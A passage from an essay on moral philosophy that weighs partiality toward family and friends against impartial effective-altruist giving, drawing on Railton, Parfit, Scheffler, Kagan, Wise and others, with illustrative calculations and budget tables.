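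Railton then considers a harder case, in which Juan lives apart from Linda and sees her every other week. One week she sounds low, and he thinks of making an extra trip. If he sent the fare to Oxfam instead, it would help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton stipulates that the well would do more good than the visit, even counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage, and that Juan knows this. Juan goes to see Linda anyway, and Railton says that he acts wrongly. But to have sent the money, Juan would have had to be less devoted to Linda, and he might also have been more cynical and self-centred and done less good over his whole life. If so, Juan ought to have the character he has, even though it leads him to act wrongly here.

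Suppose, with invented figures, that Juan gives $5,000 a year for thirty years and spends $1,100 a year on extra trips to see his wife. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life saved, his gifts save about 27 lives. A colder Juan gives the $1,100 away as well. If he kept this up for thirty years he would save 33 lives, but if he grew bitter and stopped after twenty he would save only 22. He would have to keep giving for nearly twenty-five years to save as many lives as the Juan who takes the trips. So Railton's defence of Juan depends on what keeps people giving, which psychologists have begun to study.

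### Knowing whom one is helping

Another reason to favour friends and family is knowing what they need. The philosopher Frank Jackson uses this point to defend favouritism in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). He argues that people should choose by the likely results of their acts, which they can predict better within a small, familiar group.

Suppose a woman has a free Saturday. Her brother's marriage is breaking up, and a stranger across town is in worse trouble. If she hits on the right thing to do, her brother will gain 10 units of well-being and the stranger 20. If she blunders, she will leave either of them 2 units worse off. She knows her brother well enough to have an 80 per cent chance of getting it right, but with the stranger her chance is 30 per cent. The expected gains are:

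Brother: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

Stranger: 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 2 = 4.6

She should visit her brother, even though she gives his and the stranger's interests equal weight and the stranger could gain twice as much. She should put the stranger first only if her chance of success with the stranger rose above about 44 per cent.

This argument works well for comfort, advice and birthday presents, but poorly for gifts of money. A donor who buys nets doesn't know the children who will sleep under them, but she doesn't need to, because researchers have studied such children in large numbers. If she buys $11,000 worth, and each net independently has a one in nine hundred chance of saving a life, the chance that at least one child lives because of her gift is about 86 per cent. A father paying his daughter's college fees may be less sure that she will finish her degree.

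The favouritism Jackson defends therefore shrinks as we learn more about strangers. Godwin had already seen that ignorance gives only a provisional reason for putting friends first. He told someone who preferred a friend's known merits to a stranger's unknown ones that not knowing might be "an apology for my error" but couldn't turn the error into truth.

### Sharing out the work of care

Parents also feel that they must look after their children, whether or not they are good at it. In 1988, the political philosopher Robert Goodin explained such duties as general duties that people have divided among themselves. *The Special Obligations Objection*, an article in an online textbook on utilitarianism, presents his idea as one that utilitarians can accept. Everyone has a duty to see that children get good care. If all adults tried to do this by watching over all children, they would get in one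 another's way and some children would have nobody looking after them. So it works better to make particular adults responsible for particular children.

Hospital nurses also divide up responsibility for their patients. If five nurses all rushed to whichever of thirty patients looked worst, others would be left unattended, so each nurse takes six. A nurse who neglects her own patients to look after a colleague's has failed in her duty, even though the colleague's patients matter just as much. Goodin's account has an advantage over Railton's because it gives a father a duty to feed his daughter even on days when he feels no love for her.

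Under the nurses' arrangement, if one nurse collapses, the others must take over her six patients. Likewise, orphans, refugees and children whose parents abuse them have a claim on everybody else. Most children who need nets, by contrast, have loving parents who are doing their share but don't have the $6. If the person in charge of a child can't afford what the child needs, the duty to supply it goes back to those who can. On Goodin's model, then, a rich father's duty to care for his daughter and his duty to send money abroad both come from the same general duty.

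How much the father must send depends on what other people do. Railton points out that in a country with no organised disaster relief, people everywhere may have to drop what they are doing after a flood, while in a country with a good public system their help would only get in the way. If governments paid for every net, the father could keep far more of his money without doing anything wrong. They don't, so the conflict between his daughter's needs and the strangers' is partly the result of political failure, but he still has to decide what to do this year.

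### One's own child or five others

In some cases, love still conflicts with what is impartially best. The textbook article considers a parent who can save either her own child or five others. According to the article, she ought to save the five, but she also ought to love her child in a way that will lead her to save him instead. The philosopher Derek Parfit called acts like hers blameless wrongdoing, because they are wrong but come from motives that are good to have.

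A rough calculation shows why the motive can do more good than harm. Suppose that one parent in a million ever faces this choice and that every child involved would live another seventy years. Choosing one's own child means a net loss of four lives, or 280 years. Averaged over a million parents, that is 0.00028 years each, or about two and a half hours. If a parent's fierce love adds even one good day to a child's life, an impartial planner should want parents to have that love.

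On this view, the mother at the two boats does wrong if she rows to her son, though nobody should reproach her for it. If she asked a utilitarian friend on the shore what to do, the friend would honestly have to tell her to go to the other two, but may also be glad to see her ignore the advice. This gives critics only part of what they want, since they hold that she may save her son, not merely that she deserves forgiveness afterwards. Lange notes that views like Railton's can be read as making room for required partiality but not for permissions. A person must look after a friend when that does the most good and does wrong by doing so otherwise, and so is never free to spend an evening as they like. Railton answers that people should in practice have the permissions that Scheffler called a prerogative, because having them does good.

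### Whether partiality needs a further reason

Most partialists think that love would give people reasons even if it did no good overall. In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Michael Smith imagines Bloggs, who has $100 to give either to his child or to a stranger. The stranger would benefit slightly more. All the other consequences are the same, and Bloggs knows this, so he cannot justify favoring his child by appealing to better knowledge of the child's needs or to a division of duties. He gives the money to his child. A consequentialist has to say that giving it to the stranger would have been better, though Bloggs may well have a good character. Partialists disagree, and impartialists have several arguments against their view.

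One relies on evolution. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, a Polish philosopher, developed it with Singer in a paper on Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian. The argument of de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured people who put themselves and their relatives first, whether or not they had any moral reason to do so.
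2. If a belief comes from a process that has nothing to do with its truth, people who hold it lose their justification unless they can find another.
3. So the conviction that one has stronger reasons to help one's own family loses its justification.
4. Natural selection doesn't explain the belief that one individual's good matters no more than another's, which people more plausibly reach by reasoning.

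Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, doubts the evolutionary history but grants it for the sake of argument. The principle of universal benevolence requires people to treat everyone's good impartially, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. Utilitarians fill this gap with claims such as that pain is bad. Few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If the argument discredits parental favouritism, it also discredits the belief that suffering matters, and without that belief there would be little reason to buy bed nets. Kahane suggests that the beliefs about the good life least vulnerable to the argument include the view that it consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God.

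De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that the badness of pain also stands up to careful reflection, but partialists say the same about love. The two philosophers could instead reply that anyone with toothache simply feels that it is bad. Kahane answers that feeling pain is different from perceiving that it gives people reasons. If reflection alone could show that partiality is mistaken, the evolutionary argument against it would be unnecessary.

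Kahane's answer seems right, but it leaves a narrower doubt. A father may have good reason to put his daughter first and still be a poor judge of how far to do so, since he would feel much the same whatever the correct amount was. The textbook also notes that people used to favour their own race or sex with great confidence, which is a reason to examine each kind of partiality separately. A father can point to years of bringing up his daughter, while someone who favours his own race has nothing comparable.

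A second argument is that any limit on partiality seems arbitrary. Someone might hold that a parent should save her own child even if a billion others die, a view the textbook calls Absolutist and rejects. A Moderate gives the child extra weight up to some limit, but one can always ask why that limit isn't one higher or lower. If the parent may let seven children die for the sake of hers, why not eight? Only the Absolutist and the utilitarian avoid this question, and since Absolutism is not credible, the textbook concludes that the utilitarian view is best.

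The Moderate can reply that there are adults even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes one. Impartialists also have to choose numbers that they can't derive from anything, such as weights for the happiness, knowledge, solidarity and beauty on Railton's list of goods. The argument also uses intuition selectively. The authors reject Absolutism because it is unbelievable that a billion children should die for one. Many people find it nearly as hard to believe that a mother must let her son drown because there are two children in the other boat, and this reaction is also evidence if the first one is.

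Utilitarians who think partiality is useful have one advantage here, because they can say that the line belongs wherever drawing it would do the most good. This at least gives them a criterion, even if nobody could ever apply it precisely.

### Two parents, two children

Parfit's argument against partiality is about what happens when everyone practises it. Suppose Rosa and Tom each have one child and can't communicate. Each can give either their own child a benefit worth 1 or the other's child a benefit worth 3. Each pair in the table lists the benefit to Rosa's child first.

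| | Tom helps his own child | Tom helps Rosa's child |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa helps her own child | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Rosa helps Tom's child | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Whatever Tom does, Rosa's child gets 1 more if Rosa helps her own child instead of Tom's, and the same is true for Tom. So if both parents care only about their own children, each will help their own, and each child will get 1. If both were impartial, they would help each other's children, and each child would get 3. The partial parents have both successfully followed their morality, but by its own standard both have done worse than they could have. Parfit called this the Parent's Dilemma, after the Prisoner's Dilemma, and thought that a moral theory above all shouldn't defeat itself when everyone follows it successfully. Something similar happens when parents insist on antibiotics for mild infections. Each child may gain a little, but all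 of them lose when the drugs stop working.

The trap doesn't catch every partialist. If Rosa counts a unit of benefit to her own child as worth *w* units to Tom's, and must choose between 1 unit for her child and 3 for his, she helps her own only if *w* is more than 3. Many parents' weights are surely higher than that, and for them Parfit considered a small revision. They could suspend their partiality in cases like this one, provided they expected enough others to do the same. The textbook calls this ad hoc if partiality is basic. It looks less so from the parents' side, since Rosa and Tom would both agree to such a pact for their children's sake if they could talk. But love alone can't explain why Rosa should keep to it when Tom won't find out.

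A partialist can also turn the charge of being ad hoc back on consequentialists. Smith thinks the real force of the objection from love is that if many people tried to maximise the total good, they would give up the things that make their lives worth living, and everyone would be worse off. Parfit calls this indirect collective self-defeat. Consequentialists can largely answer the objection by recommending motives other than maximising, as Railton does. But the partialist's revision also changes people's motives for the sake of better results, so it is hard to see why it should be called ad hoc when the consequentialist's is called sophisticated.

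These arguments rest on the idea that morality must provide a neutral point of view for settling conflicts. Godwin recommended imagining an angel with no stake in human quarrels looking down on them. *Ethical credentials of partiality*, by Slote's critic John Cottingham, connects Godwin with Adam Smith and, in recent philosophy, Thomas Nagel. Nagel argued that people who stand back from their own concerns see that what they care about matters in itself, and that nothing singles out their own case. A partialist can agree that every child matters equally from the angel's point of view, but it doesn't follow that Rosa should act from that point of view.

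### Whether love matters for the wrong reason

Even if all the arguments for useful partiality work, critics may say that they defend something other than love. Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, call a theory alienating if accepting it stops a person from properly taking part in some ideal, such as friendship. If such ideals have authority of their own, they are counterexamples to consequentialism unless its defenders can explain that authority or explain it away.

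Utilitarians have tried to do so in two ways. One is Railton's, and the other is what *The Alienation Objection* calls the subsumption strategy. On this view, wanting the greatest total good already involves caring about each person directly, much as Chappell's rescuer has a separate reason to save each miner. This deals with the coldness, because Juan can care about Linda for her own sake and about each villager for theirs. But it doesn't give Linda priority over the villagers, and without that priority he has no reason to take the trip.

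Railton's approach keeps the priority in practice, so the complaint against it is different. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, think he misplaces the problem, which lies in the conditions that govern a relationship, beyond the motives a person acts on. A salesman who enjoys a weekly lunch with a client but would stop as soon as the contract ended has a business relationship, however warm the lunches are. Linda might worry that she is in the client's position, since Juan's commitment to her is also conditional.

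Railton denies that conditions always spoil love. A man can be devoted to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, although at most one of those commitments can take priority when they conflict. Many people would also leave a husband who turned out to be a torturer, and nobody thinks less of their marriages for it. Juan's condition comes from his moral character, which may be part of what Linda loves in him.

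Juan won't abandon Linda to pay for one well, but the details of the condition still matter. Suppose reliable research showed that colder men didn't burn out and kept giving for thirty years. In the earlier example, becoming colder would then save 33 lives instead of 27, and a sophisticated consequentialist in Juan's place ought to start trying to love his wife less. Most wives would object to this more than to the torturer clause. Railton might reply that he counts relationships like theirs as good in themselves, so damaging one is a real loss. But the loss would have to be very large to outweigh six lives. And if loving marriages are good in themselves, other people's are too, so Juan should neglect his own whenever that would save two equally good ones. Yet Juan values his life with Linda in particular, and no number of other good marriages could replace it.

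### What a father may spend

The indirect arguments support some kinds of partiality much more than others, and they strongly support partiality with time and attention. A father is usually much better placed than anyone else to comfort his daughter or notice that she is unhappy at school, and the hours he spends with her would do far less good for anyone in another country.

Spending money on one's family is harder to justify on impartial grounds, because a stranger can use the money just as well and often far better. An impartial father should spend another dollar on his daughter only if it would do as much good, counting side effects, as it would anywhere else. At GiveWell's estimated cost of saving a life, $1,000 saves about 0.18 of a life, or around eleven years if a child it saves would live another sixty. Spending that money on a laptop for a teenager does less good directly, so the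 father has to rely on side effects, such as preserving the affection that makes him a decent man and a steady donor. He can also point out that people recoil from those who neglect their families, so a movement that encouraged neglect would lose supporters.

Those effects are real, but they mostly protect a basic level of spending. A daughter whose father never bought her anything would have good reason to doubt him. If he paid for a cheaper college and explained why, she might well forgive him, and the money saved could save several lives. The idea of blameless wrongdoing doesn't do much to excuse him either. An impartial planner can tolerate a parent's choosing her own child over five others because it almost never happens, but the father makes a choice of this kind whenever he spends money. If a disposition leads to the worse choice once in a million lives, the average loss is a couple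 of hours of life per person. If it does so every month, the loss may be larger than all the good the disposition does.

Godwin saw this more clearly than many of his successors. He told readers to treat their property as a trust, and said that a rich man had no right to spend a shilling on a whim. He also thought that little was yet known about how to use money for the public good, but much more is known now. Someone who finds that impartial reasons support everything he already spends on his family should check his calculations. An honest calculation would justify a well-off family's evenings together, but not a fair amount of its spending on things like furniture.

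### If partiality did no good

Suppose a pill made people wholly impartial without making them depressed or ineffective. *The Special Obligations Objection* considers something like this and argues that the agent's health isn't the only thing at stake, because children need particular people to care for them. That is a good reason for actual parents to refuse the pill. But if the children would flourish too, perhaps because everyone had taken it and every child had a whole town of devoted adults, the case would separate those who value partiality for its effects from those who don't.

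The utilitarian should then say that people ought to take it. If it raised love for strangers to the level of love for family, which is how Chappell pictures ideal impartiality, it needn't make anyone colder. A woman who took it would love her son as much as before, but she would love the other two children just as much, and when the boats capsized she would go to them instead of him.

Anyone who still thinks that something has gone wrong believes the mother had a reason to go to her son that never depended on whether going was useful. Utilitarians may call this a leftover feeling from a world in which partiality was useful, but Kahane's dilemma makes that hard to prove. The veil of ignorance gives them a better reply. Behind it, each of the three children would want her to take the pill, because each would have a two in three chance of living if she took it and a one in three chance if she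 didn't. They might also want to know what it would be like to grow up with a mother who had taken it, and the example only assumes, without an explanation, that they wouldn't miss anything.

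## Effective altruism as one part of a life

Utilitarians have to say whether the mother should take the pill. Many effective altruists think that they themselves don't have to, because they see effective altruism as a project and not as a theory of how to live. People who join use some of their money or time to help others as much as they can, and they can hold almost any view about love. Effective altruists who see it this way concede more to partiality than Railton did. Juan doesn't have to justify his extra trip to see Linda by the good it does, as long as he pays for it with money he hasn't set aside for helping others.

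### Where the maximising stops

MacAskill's definition supports this reply, since it applies maximising only to resources that someone has already set aside. Even its practical half involves only trying to improve the world, not improving it as much as possible. In his notes on the movement, the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that the usual short descriptions, such as using evidence and reason to do the most good possible, are all about maximising, and that many members back away from them. He thinks effective altruism comes in different strengths, depending on how far a person accepts the maximising.

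The political scientist Yascha Mounk, a critic of effective altruism, tells a story in *The Problem with Effective Altruism* about a prominent effective altruist at Oxford who borrowed a classmate's toaster and ignored her reminders to return it. Months later she found it in his kitchen, covered in mould. He explained that he had calculated that he would do more good by working on his thesis. Mounk suspects that the story is exaggerated and possibly invented. But anyone who thinks of effective altruism as one project among others can say that the man's answer was wrong because he owed her the toaster, and wanting to do good with his own time didn't cancel that obligation.

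In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) calls this position beneficentrism, the view that promoting everyone's welfare is deeply important and should be a central project in a person's life. Utilitarians think that this is the whole of morality. Others can add duties to their children, limits on how they may treat people, and permission to pursue their own interests. Chappell finds the utilitarian view appealing, but he argues that people can join the movement without sharing it. Someone could first meet their special obligations, assuming that these have limits, and then help others as effectively as possible with what is left.

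Beneficence itself is impartial, as Chappell argued against Slote, but a woman deciding whether to take her sister to lunch doesn't have to treat her as a stranger. Chappell's word "central" excludes some people who meet MacAskill's definition, such as a man who gives $5 a year to the best charity he can find. Helping others is hardly a central project of his life.

### Two budgets

In practice, many effective altruists set aside part of their income for giving, usually the tenth that members of Giving What We Can pledge. Julia Wise, who wrote about the mother and the art museum, keeps one pot of money for improving the world and another for her own life. If a friend is raising money for a sick uncle, Wise gives from the second pot, which also pays for coffee with friends. She gives to support the friendship and doesn't try to show that this is the best use of the money. She works on Monday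 mornings and makes pancakes for her children on Sundays, and doesn't expect either activity to serve the purpose of the other.

Wise's more recent post *In a discouraging world you can afford to change things* describes her weeping at a Christmas play in Boston in which a poor child freezes to death. Her family had paid $75 to see it. She estimates that saving a real child from dying of malaria would cost about $3,000, 40 times as much as the tickets. She still calls a budget for having a good life in one's community "totally valid", and urges readers to set aside a meaningful sum for changing the world as well.

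Her husband, Jeff Kaufman, explains the reason for a fixed amount in *How we spend money*. Constantly weighing each purchase against the good the money could do elsewhere is exhausting and spoils whatever one buys. So once a year the couple divided their money into two parts, one to donate and one to keep for themselves. After that, buying a cinema ticket didn't reduce what they could give to Oxfam. They still gave away half their income for seven years, according to Wise in *Donations and budgeting 15 years in*.

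A simple household budget shows how this works. Suppose that a couple with one daughter bring home $100,000 a year and divide it like this:

| Purpose | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10,000 |
| Housing, food, transport and insurance | 58,000 |
| Their daughter's childcare, lessons and college fund | 14,000 |
| Retirement savings | 8,000 |
| Holidays, friends, concerts and gifts to causes they love | 10,000 |

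At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life saved, the nets save about 1.8 lives a year. In March a friend asks for help with a hospital bill, and the couple send $300 and eat out less that spring. In September their daughter wants a cello, so they spend less on their holiday. Neither choice changes how much they give for nets. In January they reconsider the whole budget and whether to give $12,000 next year, which would save about a third of a life more.

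The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, defended a similar separation on different grounds. "Utilons" are units of good done, and "fuzzies" are the warm feelings people get from doing it. Yudkowsky once knocked on a neighbour's door to say that their car boot was open. He already worked for a charity, so he couldn't defend this as the best use of a minute, but he thought such acts kept him altruistic. He advises people to buy their fuzzies cheaply, by helping someone in person, and then to give where their money is expected to do the most good. A donor who writes a $10 million cheque to a breast cancer charity gets less joy than she would from turning one person's life around, and does far less good than she could elsewhere. He suggests spending at least twenty times as much on utilons as on fuzzies. The couple who give $10,000 to nets could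 then spend up to $500 on gifts that make them feel good.

Yudkowsky and Wise would both approve of the $300 for the hospital bill, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky would count it as a kind of overhead that someone who never lost heart could do without. Wise would send the money even if it did nothing for her motivation, because she wants to be a good friend. Only Wise's reason satisfies critics like Williams, because it doesn't justify the friendship by its results.

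But separate budgets don't change what a dollar could do. The cello money would have bought nets if the couple had decided differently in January. They have a good way to make decisions for most of the year, but they need a reason for setting aside $10,000 rather than $30,000.

### Loving, dancing and helping

Some effective altruists have tried to do without the line. Tyler Alterman, who helped to start the movement's main conferences, describes his attempt in an essay. He had read an article that proposed dead children as a unit of currency, assuming that $800 would save one. He could raise about that much in the time it took to watch a film, so he decided that watching films made him a murderer. He worked twelve to fourteen hours a day, stopped making art and calling his mother, and looked down on colleagues who still played video games. When he began to tire, he allowed himself films,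 dancing and a girlfriend because they would keep him productive. But he kept wanting them to refresh him faster. They stopped giving him any pleasure, and he spent most of the next three years in a deep depression.

Alterman recovered after asking where his obligation to help came from. He imagined that the universe had declared him good whatever he did, and found that he would still want to save Singer's drowning child. In his Twitter poll, 96 per cent of the 697 people who answered a similar question gave the same answer. He decided that he had been using obligation as a whip to make himself do what he already wanted. He wanted to help for its own sake, just as he wanted to love and dance, and he thought ranking helping above them made no more sense than ranking eating above sleeping. He later told readers that he still agreed with the movement's broad philosophy, and that the right kind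 of community could reduce the trade-offs its members face.

This is one man's experience, though he believes it is common among the most devoted members. It supports part of Railton's view. Railton's tennis player won more matches only because he truly came to love playing. Alterman kept checking whether the dancing was useful, and so got little out of it. Someone who uses Wise's budgets doesn't have to check whether an activity is useful.

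The comparison with eating and sleeping, however, overlooks the harm to other people. People who sleep badly mostly harm themselves, but if Alterman dances when he could have been raising money, a child he has never met may die, and his better-balanced life is no comfort to the child's parents. A desire to help also cannot replace an obligation for everyone, because many people have very little of that desire. Alterman's argument can justify rest for a generous person, but it gives a selfish person who accepts it no reason to start giving.

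Limiting maximising to a giving budget may not remove its dangers. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, argued that maximising is dangerous unless people are sure they are maximising the right thing, and that effective altruists can't define or measure what they are trying to maximise. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, thought the movement had mostly avoided disaster because of its members' good judgement and dislike of extremes, and that its ideas alone offered too little guidance. Two months later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Karnofsky has since said that he would now write a less reassuring essay.

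Limiting the resources people devote to doing good would not have prevented this kind of wrong. If Bankman-Fried had set aside a tenth of his time for doing good and used it to steal for charity, the theft would still have been wrong. So the project reply has to limit the means people use as well as the resources. Chappell's version does, because it lets people keep every ordinary rule against harming others to produce more good overall.

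### How much a person may keep

The couple still need a reason for their $10,000. Scheffler's personal prerogative is the best-known attempt to say how much weight people may give to their own lives. Before stating it in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994, first published 1982), Scheffler rejects an idea that looks much like a separate budget: requiring people to produce the best results half the time and letting them do whatever they like the other half. He thinks this would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and so damage the integrity it was supposed to protect. It would also let the egoist do anything, including hurting people for pleasure.

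The couple can answer the second complaint, because they don't think the $90,000 they keep is beyond morality. They owe their daughter care, and they must pay their debts. The first complaint is more worrying. Their life does look divided, since they think impartially about strangers for one day in January and then hardly think about them again until the next year. Alterman might reply that he was far more divided when he tried to live by a single aim.

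Scheffler would give people some extra weight for their own interests in every decision. Suppose that declining to do what is best would cost others *L*, and that doing it would cost the agent *C*. If *M* is the extra weight, the agent may decline unless

*L* > *M* × *C*.

Strictly, Scheffler compares total outcomes, which include the agent's own loss, so the multiplier should be *M* + 1, but the difference is small. He also holds that doing what is best is always permissible. He doesn't say how large *M* is.

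To see what different values of *M* would mean for one donor, suppose that she has $100,000 to spend this year, and that a child saved by a net would live another sixty healthy years. At $5,500 per life saved, each dollar she gives buys about 0.011 years of life. Suppose also that she would pay about $100,000 for an extra healthy year, a figure American health economists often use, and that losing a dollar hurts her twice as much when she has half as much money. Then if she has *y* dollars left, giving up one more costs her 1/*y* years. She must keep giving as long as

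60 ÷ 5,500 > *M* ÷ *y*,

which means as long as she has more than about $92 × *M*.

| *M* | She may keep about | She must give about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $900 | $99,100 |
| 500 | $45,800 | $54,200 |
| 1,000 | $91,700 | $8,300 |

Even if she counts her own interests ten times as much as a stranger's (a multiplier, *M*, of 10), she would be left with about $2.50 a day. In practice she would stop giving sooner, because she couldn't keep her job on that, but she would have to live very poorly. If *M* is 1,000, she must give about 8 per cent, close to what Giving What We Can asks of its members.

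The resemblance to the pledge is partly a coincidence. On these assumptions everyone may keep the same sum, so a neighbour with $60,000 doesn't have to give anything and another with $1 million must give away more than $900,000. The result also depends heavily on the cost of saving a life. If it is $3,000, as Wise estimates, the donor could keep only $50,000, even with a multiplier of 1,000. If it is $8,000, the figure GiveWell used in its example of a late gift, she wouldn't have to give anything. So what she owes could change from nothing to half her income when researchers revise their estimates. A flat tenth is much easier to live by, but it is hard to see why morality should require exactly that.

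One reason the pledge might bind people who weren't obliged to make it is that, as Scheffler suggests, someone who makes a promise ordinarily gives up the right to put their own interests ahead of it. If so, a woman who has pledged a tenth isn't entitled to stop giving because she wants a better car, though she might be if breaking the pledge would do more good overall.

The same multiplier also has to work in Singer's pond case. Suppose the donor passes a drowning child while wearing an $11,000 watch that she has no time to take off. By the same assumptions, she would lose about six weeks of healthy life by ruining the watch. The child would lose sixty years, about 515 times as much. If *M* is 1,000, she may save the watch and let the child drown. She must save the child only if *M* is below about 515, but then she must also give away more than half her income. No single multiplier gives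 both answers that most people want, that she must ruin the watch and that she may keep most of her salary.

A defender of the prerogative could add a separate duty to rescue people in immediate danger, but that brings back Mogensen's problem of why those people should come before a larger number of others. Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) instead replaces Scheffler's fixed proportion with a more flexible relation between sacrifices and reasons, so that the extra weight could, for example, depend on the size of the sacrifice. That might fit people's judgements better, but each new adjustment makes the rule look more like a record of those judgements than an explanation of them.

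Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, reviewed Scheffler's book with two other works and complained that philosophers usually assume such a permission "without even a word in its defense". He also argued that two defences go wrong. David Heyd, an Israeli philosopher, had claimed that reasons to help others and reasons to pursue one's own ends can't be compared in strength. If so, nobody would ever have to help, even when helping required no sacrifice. Thomas Nagel thought that the two could be compared, and that personal reasons are sometimes stronger. But when they are, a woman who gives up her holiday to buy nets is acting against the stronger reason, and it is unclear why she may do so, let alone why people admire her for it.

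This is awkward for anyone who defends separate budgets by saying that love and helping are different goals. If the two goals can't be compared, the couple could reasonably set aside nothing for strangers. If they can be compared, the couple need some account of how to weigh one against the other, and the project reply doesn't include one.

### If you give, give effectively

Some philosophers have tried to support the movement's advice without settling how much anyone must give. They rely on conditional obligations, which apply only to people who choose to help. In an example from Joe Horton, a building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by could save one of them or both, and either way would lose both arms. Few people think he has to make that sacrifice, but if he does make it, he would surely do wrong to save only one child when he could save both without losing anything more.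 Theron Pummer has applied this reasoning to charity. Perhaps nobody has to give away $5,500, but a person who does should send it where it will do the most good. Chappell makes the related point that cost is a natural excuse for not giving more, but choosing a better charity usually costs nothing extra.

Brian Berkey, an American philosopher, argues in "Effectiveness and Demandingness" that such conditional obligations cover only a narrow range of gifts. Roughly, he thinks that givers often do sacrifice something by choosing a better charity. If a woman who gives every year to the hospice where her mother died sent the money to a malaria charity instead, she would give up something that matters to her, perhaps more than a holiday does. If she has a prerogative to spend $5,500 on a holiday, it's hard to see why she may not spend it on the hospice. The conditional obligation would still apply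 to someone who has no attachment to either charity, or who can choose between two charities that hand out the same nets in the same villages.

An effective altruist could insist that giving to the hospice is wrong, even though going on holiday is not. But that implies that a woman who is unwilling to buy nets ought to take the holiday, which leaves the hospice with nothing. Horton raised this problem about the collapsing building, where the same reasoning implies that someone who won't save both children should save neither. His solution was that people willing to make the sacrifice ought to save both, so the man who saves only one has no excuse. The hospice donor has an excuse if she isn't willing to make the same sacrifice for strangers.

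Berkey concludes that effective altruists can't avoid the question of how much people must give. To say that most gifts to less effective charities are wrong, they must say that the givers already owed that money to people in greater need. Once they accept that duty to give, they can no longer describe effective altruism as an optional project. They could instead keep describing it that way and stop calling such gifts wrong. Many who favor the optional view also want to keep criticizing these gifts, and it isn't clear that they can consistently do both.

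### Guide dogs and the size of the tent

The movement could also avoid telling the hospice donor that she is wrong by letting her in. Berg (2018), in *Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?*, considers what would happen if anyone who promoted their own values as effectively as possible could count as an effective altruist. Anne cares about reproductive rights and gives to charities that secure them for very poor women abroad. Beatriz, an American, gives to similar groups in the United States. Chuck lives in a rich town where care is already good, and gives to the organisation his sister works for because he values supporting her. Anyone who admits Anne because she acts effectively on her values has no principled way to exclude Chuck.

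Berg thinks that a movement this wide would do little more than encourage giving. It could tell donors to choose the better of two charities that do exactly the same thing, but most people already believe they should. So Berg argues that effective altruists must keep a single standard, the impartial good, and accept that many people will stay outside the movement.

Berg finds nothing in the movement's core ideas that determines how much members must give, and leaves open whether someone who once gave $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation is an effective altruist. Oddly, that person has a better claim to belong than a woman who gives $50,000 a year to train guide dogs. But this is what we should expect if effective altruism is a project with a goal, just as a bad chess player has a better claim to be playing chess than a brilliant violinist does.

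Other effective altruists have said that the movement welcomes many moral views, causes and ways of gathering evidence. In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Lim argues that if this is so, they can't criticise other people's charities the way they do. For example, Singer and MacAskill both compare providing guide dogs with preventing trachoma, a disease that causes blindness. Training a dog and giving it to a blind person costs $40,000 to $50,000, while preventing a case of trachoma in a poor country costs $20 to $100. For the price of one dog, a donor could protect at least 400 people.

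Lim replies that the two charities may have different aims. Someone who pays for a guide dog may want her own society to be fair to its blind members, so that they can travel, work and meet people as others do. Preventing trachoma abroad doesn't serve that aim. The comparison assumes that well-being is the only thing that counts, and effective altruists who say they welcome other values can't assume this. Lim thinks they should instead say that well-being is one thing worth promoting, and that preventing trachoma promotes more of it. The guide-dog donor can accept that claim without changing where she gives.

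The donor can still be criticised on this view. If another charity trains equally good dogs in the same city for half the price, she should switch. Effective altruists may be able to show that fairness favours the people at risk of trachoma, but Lim says they have to argue for this. They could also reply that they can't welcome every cause. Lim agrees, since otherwise a group devoted to refining people's taste in alcohol could join by doing this very well, but thinks effective altruists need to explain where the limits are.

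This criticism succeeds against effective altruists who claim to be neutral between values, but not against Berg's narrower movement, which openly uses an impartial standard. The difficulty for that movement is that the guide-dog donor may never have meant to take part in it. Wise would probably tell her that guide dogs are a fine thing to support from her personal budget, and ask whether she has a separate budget for improving the world. She might answer that she doesn't, and that nobody has shown her why she should.

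Chappell thinks effective altruists can still advise Lim's donor without blaming her. Even when people go beyond their duty, he thinks, some choices are better than others, and a generous donor who picks a worse one has made a mistake that others have no standing to condemn. He would reserve criticism for gifts that waste enormous opportunities. But Lim's donor would deny that she has made a mistake, since she knows what the money could do abroad and cares more about fairness at home. Telling her that effective altruism is only a project won't change her mind. An effective altruist has to argue that the people at risk of trachoma have a stronger claim on her than she thinks.

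## Counting hard-to-measure goods within impartial reasoning

Effective altruists can argue with Lim's guide-dog donor without asking her to stop caring about fairness. If blind people live better when they can travel and work as others do, an impartial comparison should count that improvement as a benefit. It should also count the comfort of friends, the pleasure of a concert, and the courage people take from another person's example. On this view, critics may well be right that the calculations leave out love and inspiration, and the remedy is to estimate those benefits roughly and add them.

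This reply suits critics who think such goods matter because they make lives better, but it is much less convincing to someone who thinks that a painting has value even if nobody enjoys it, or that music and survival cannot be measured on a common scale.

### What an evening at the hall would have to be worth

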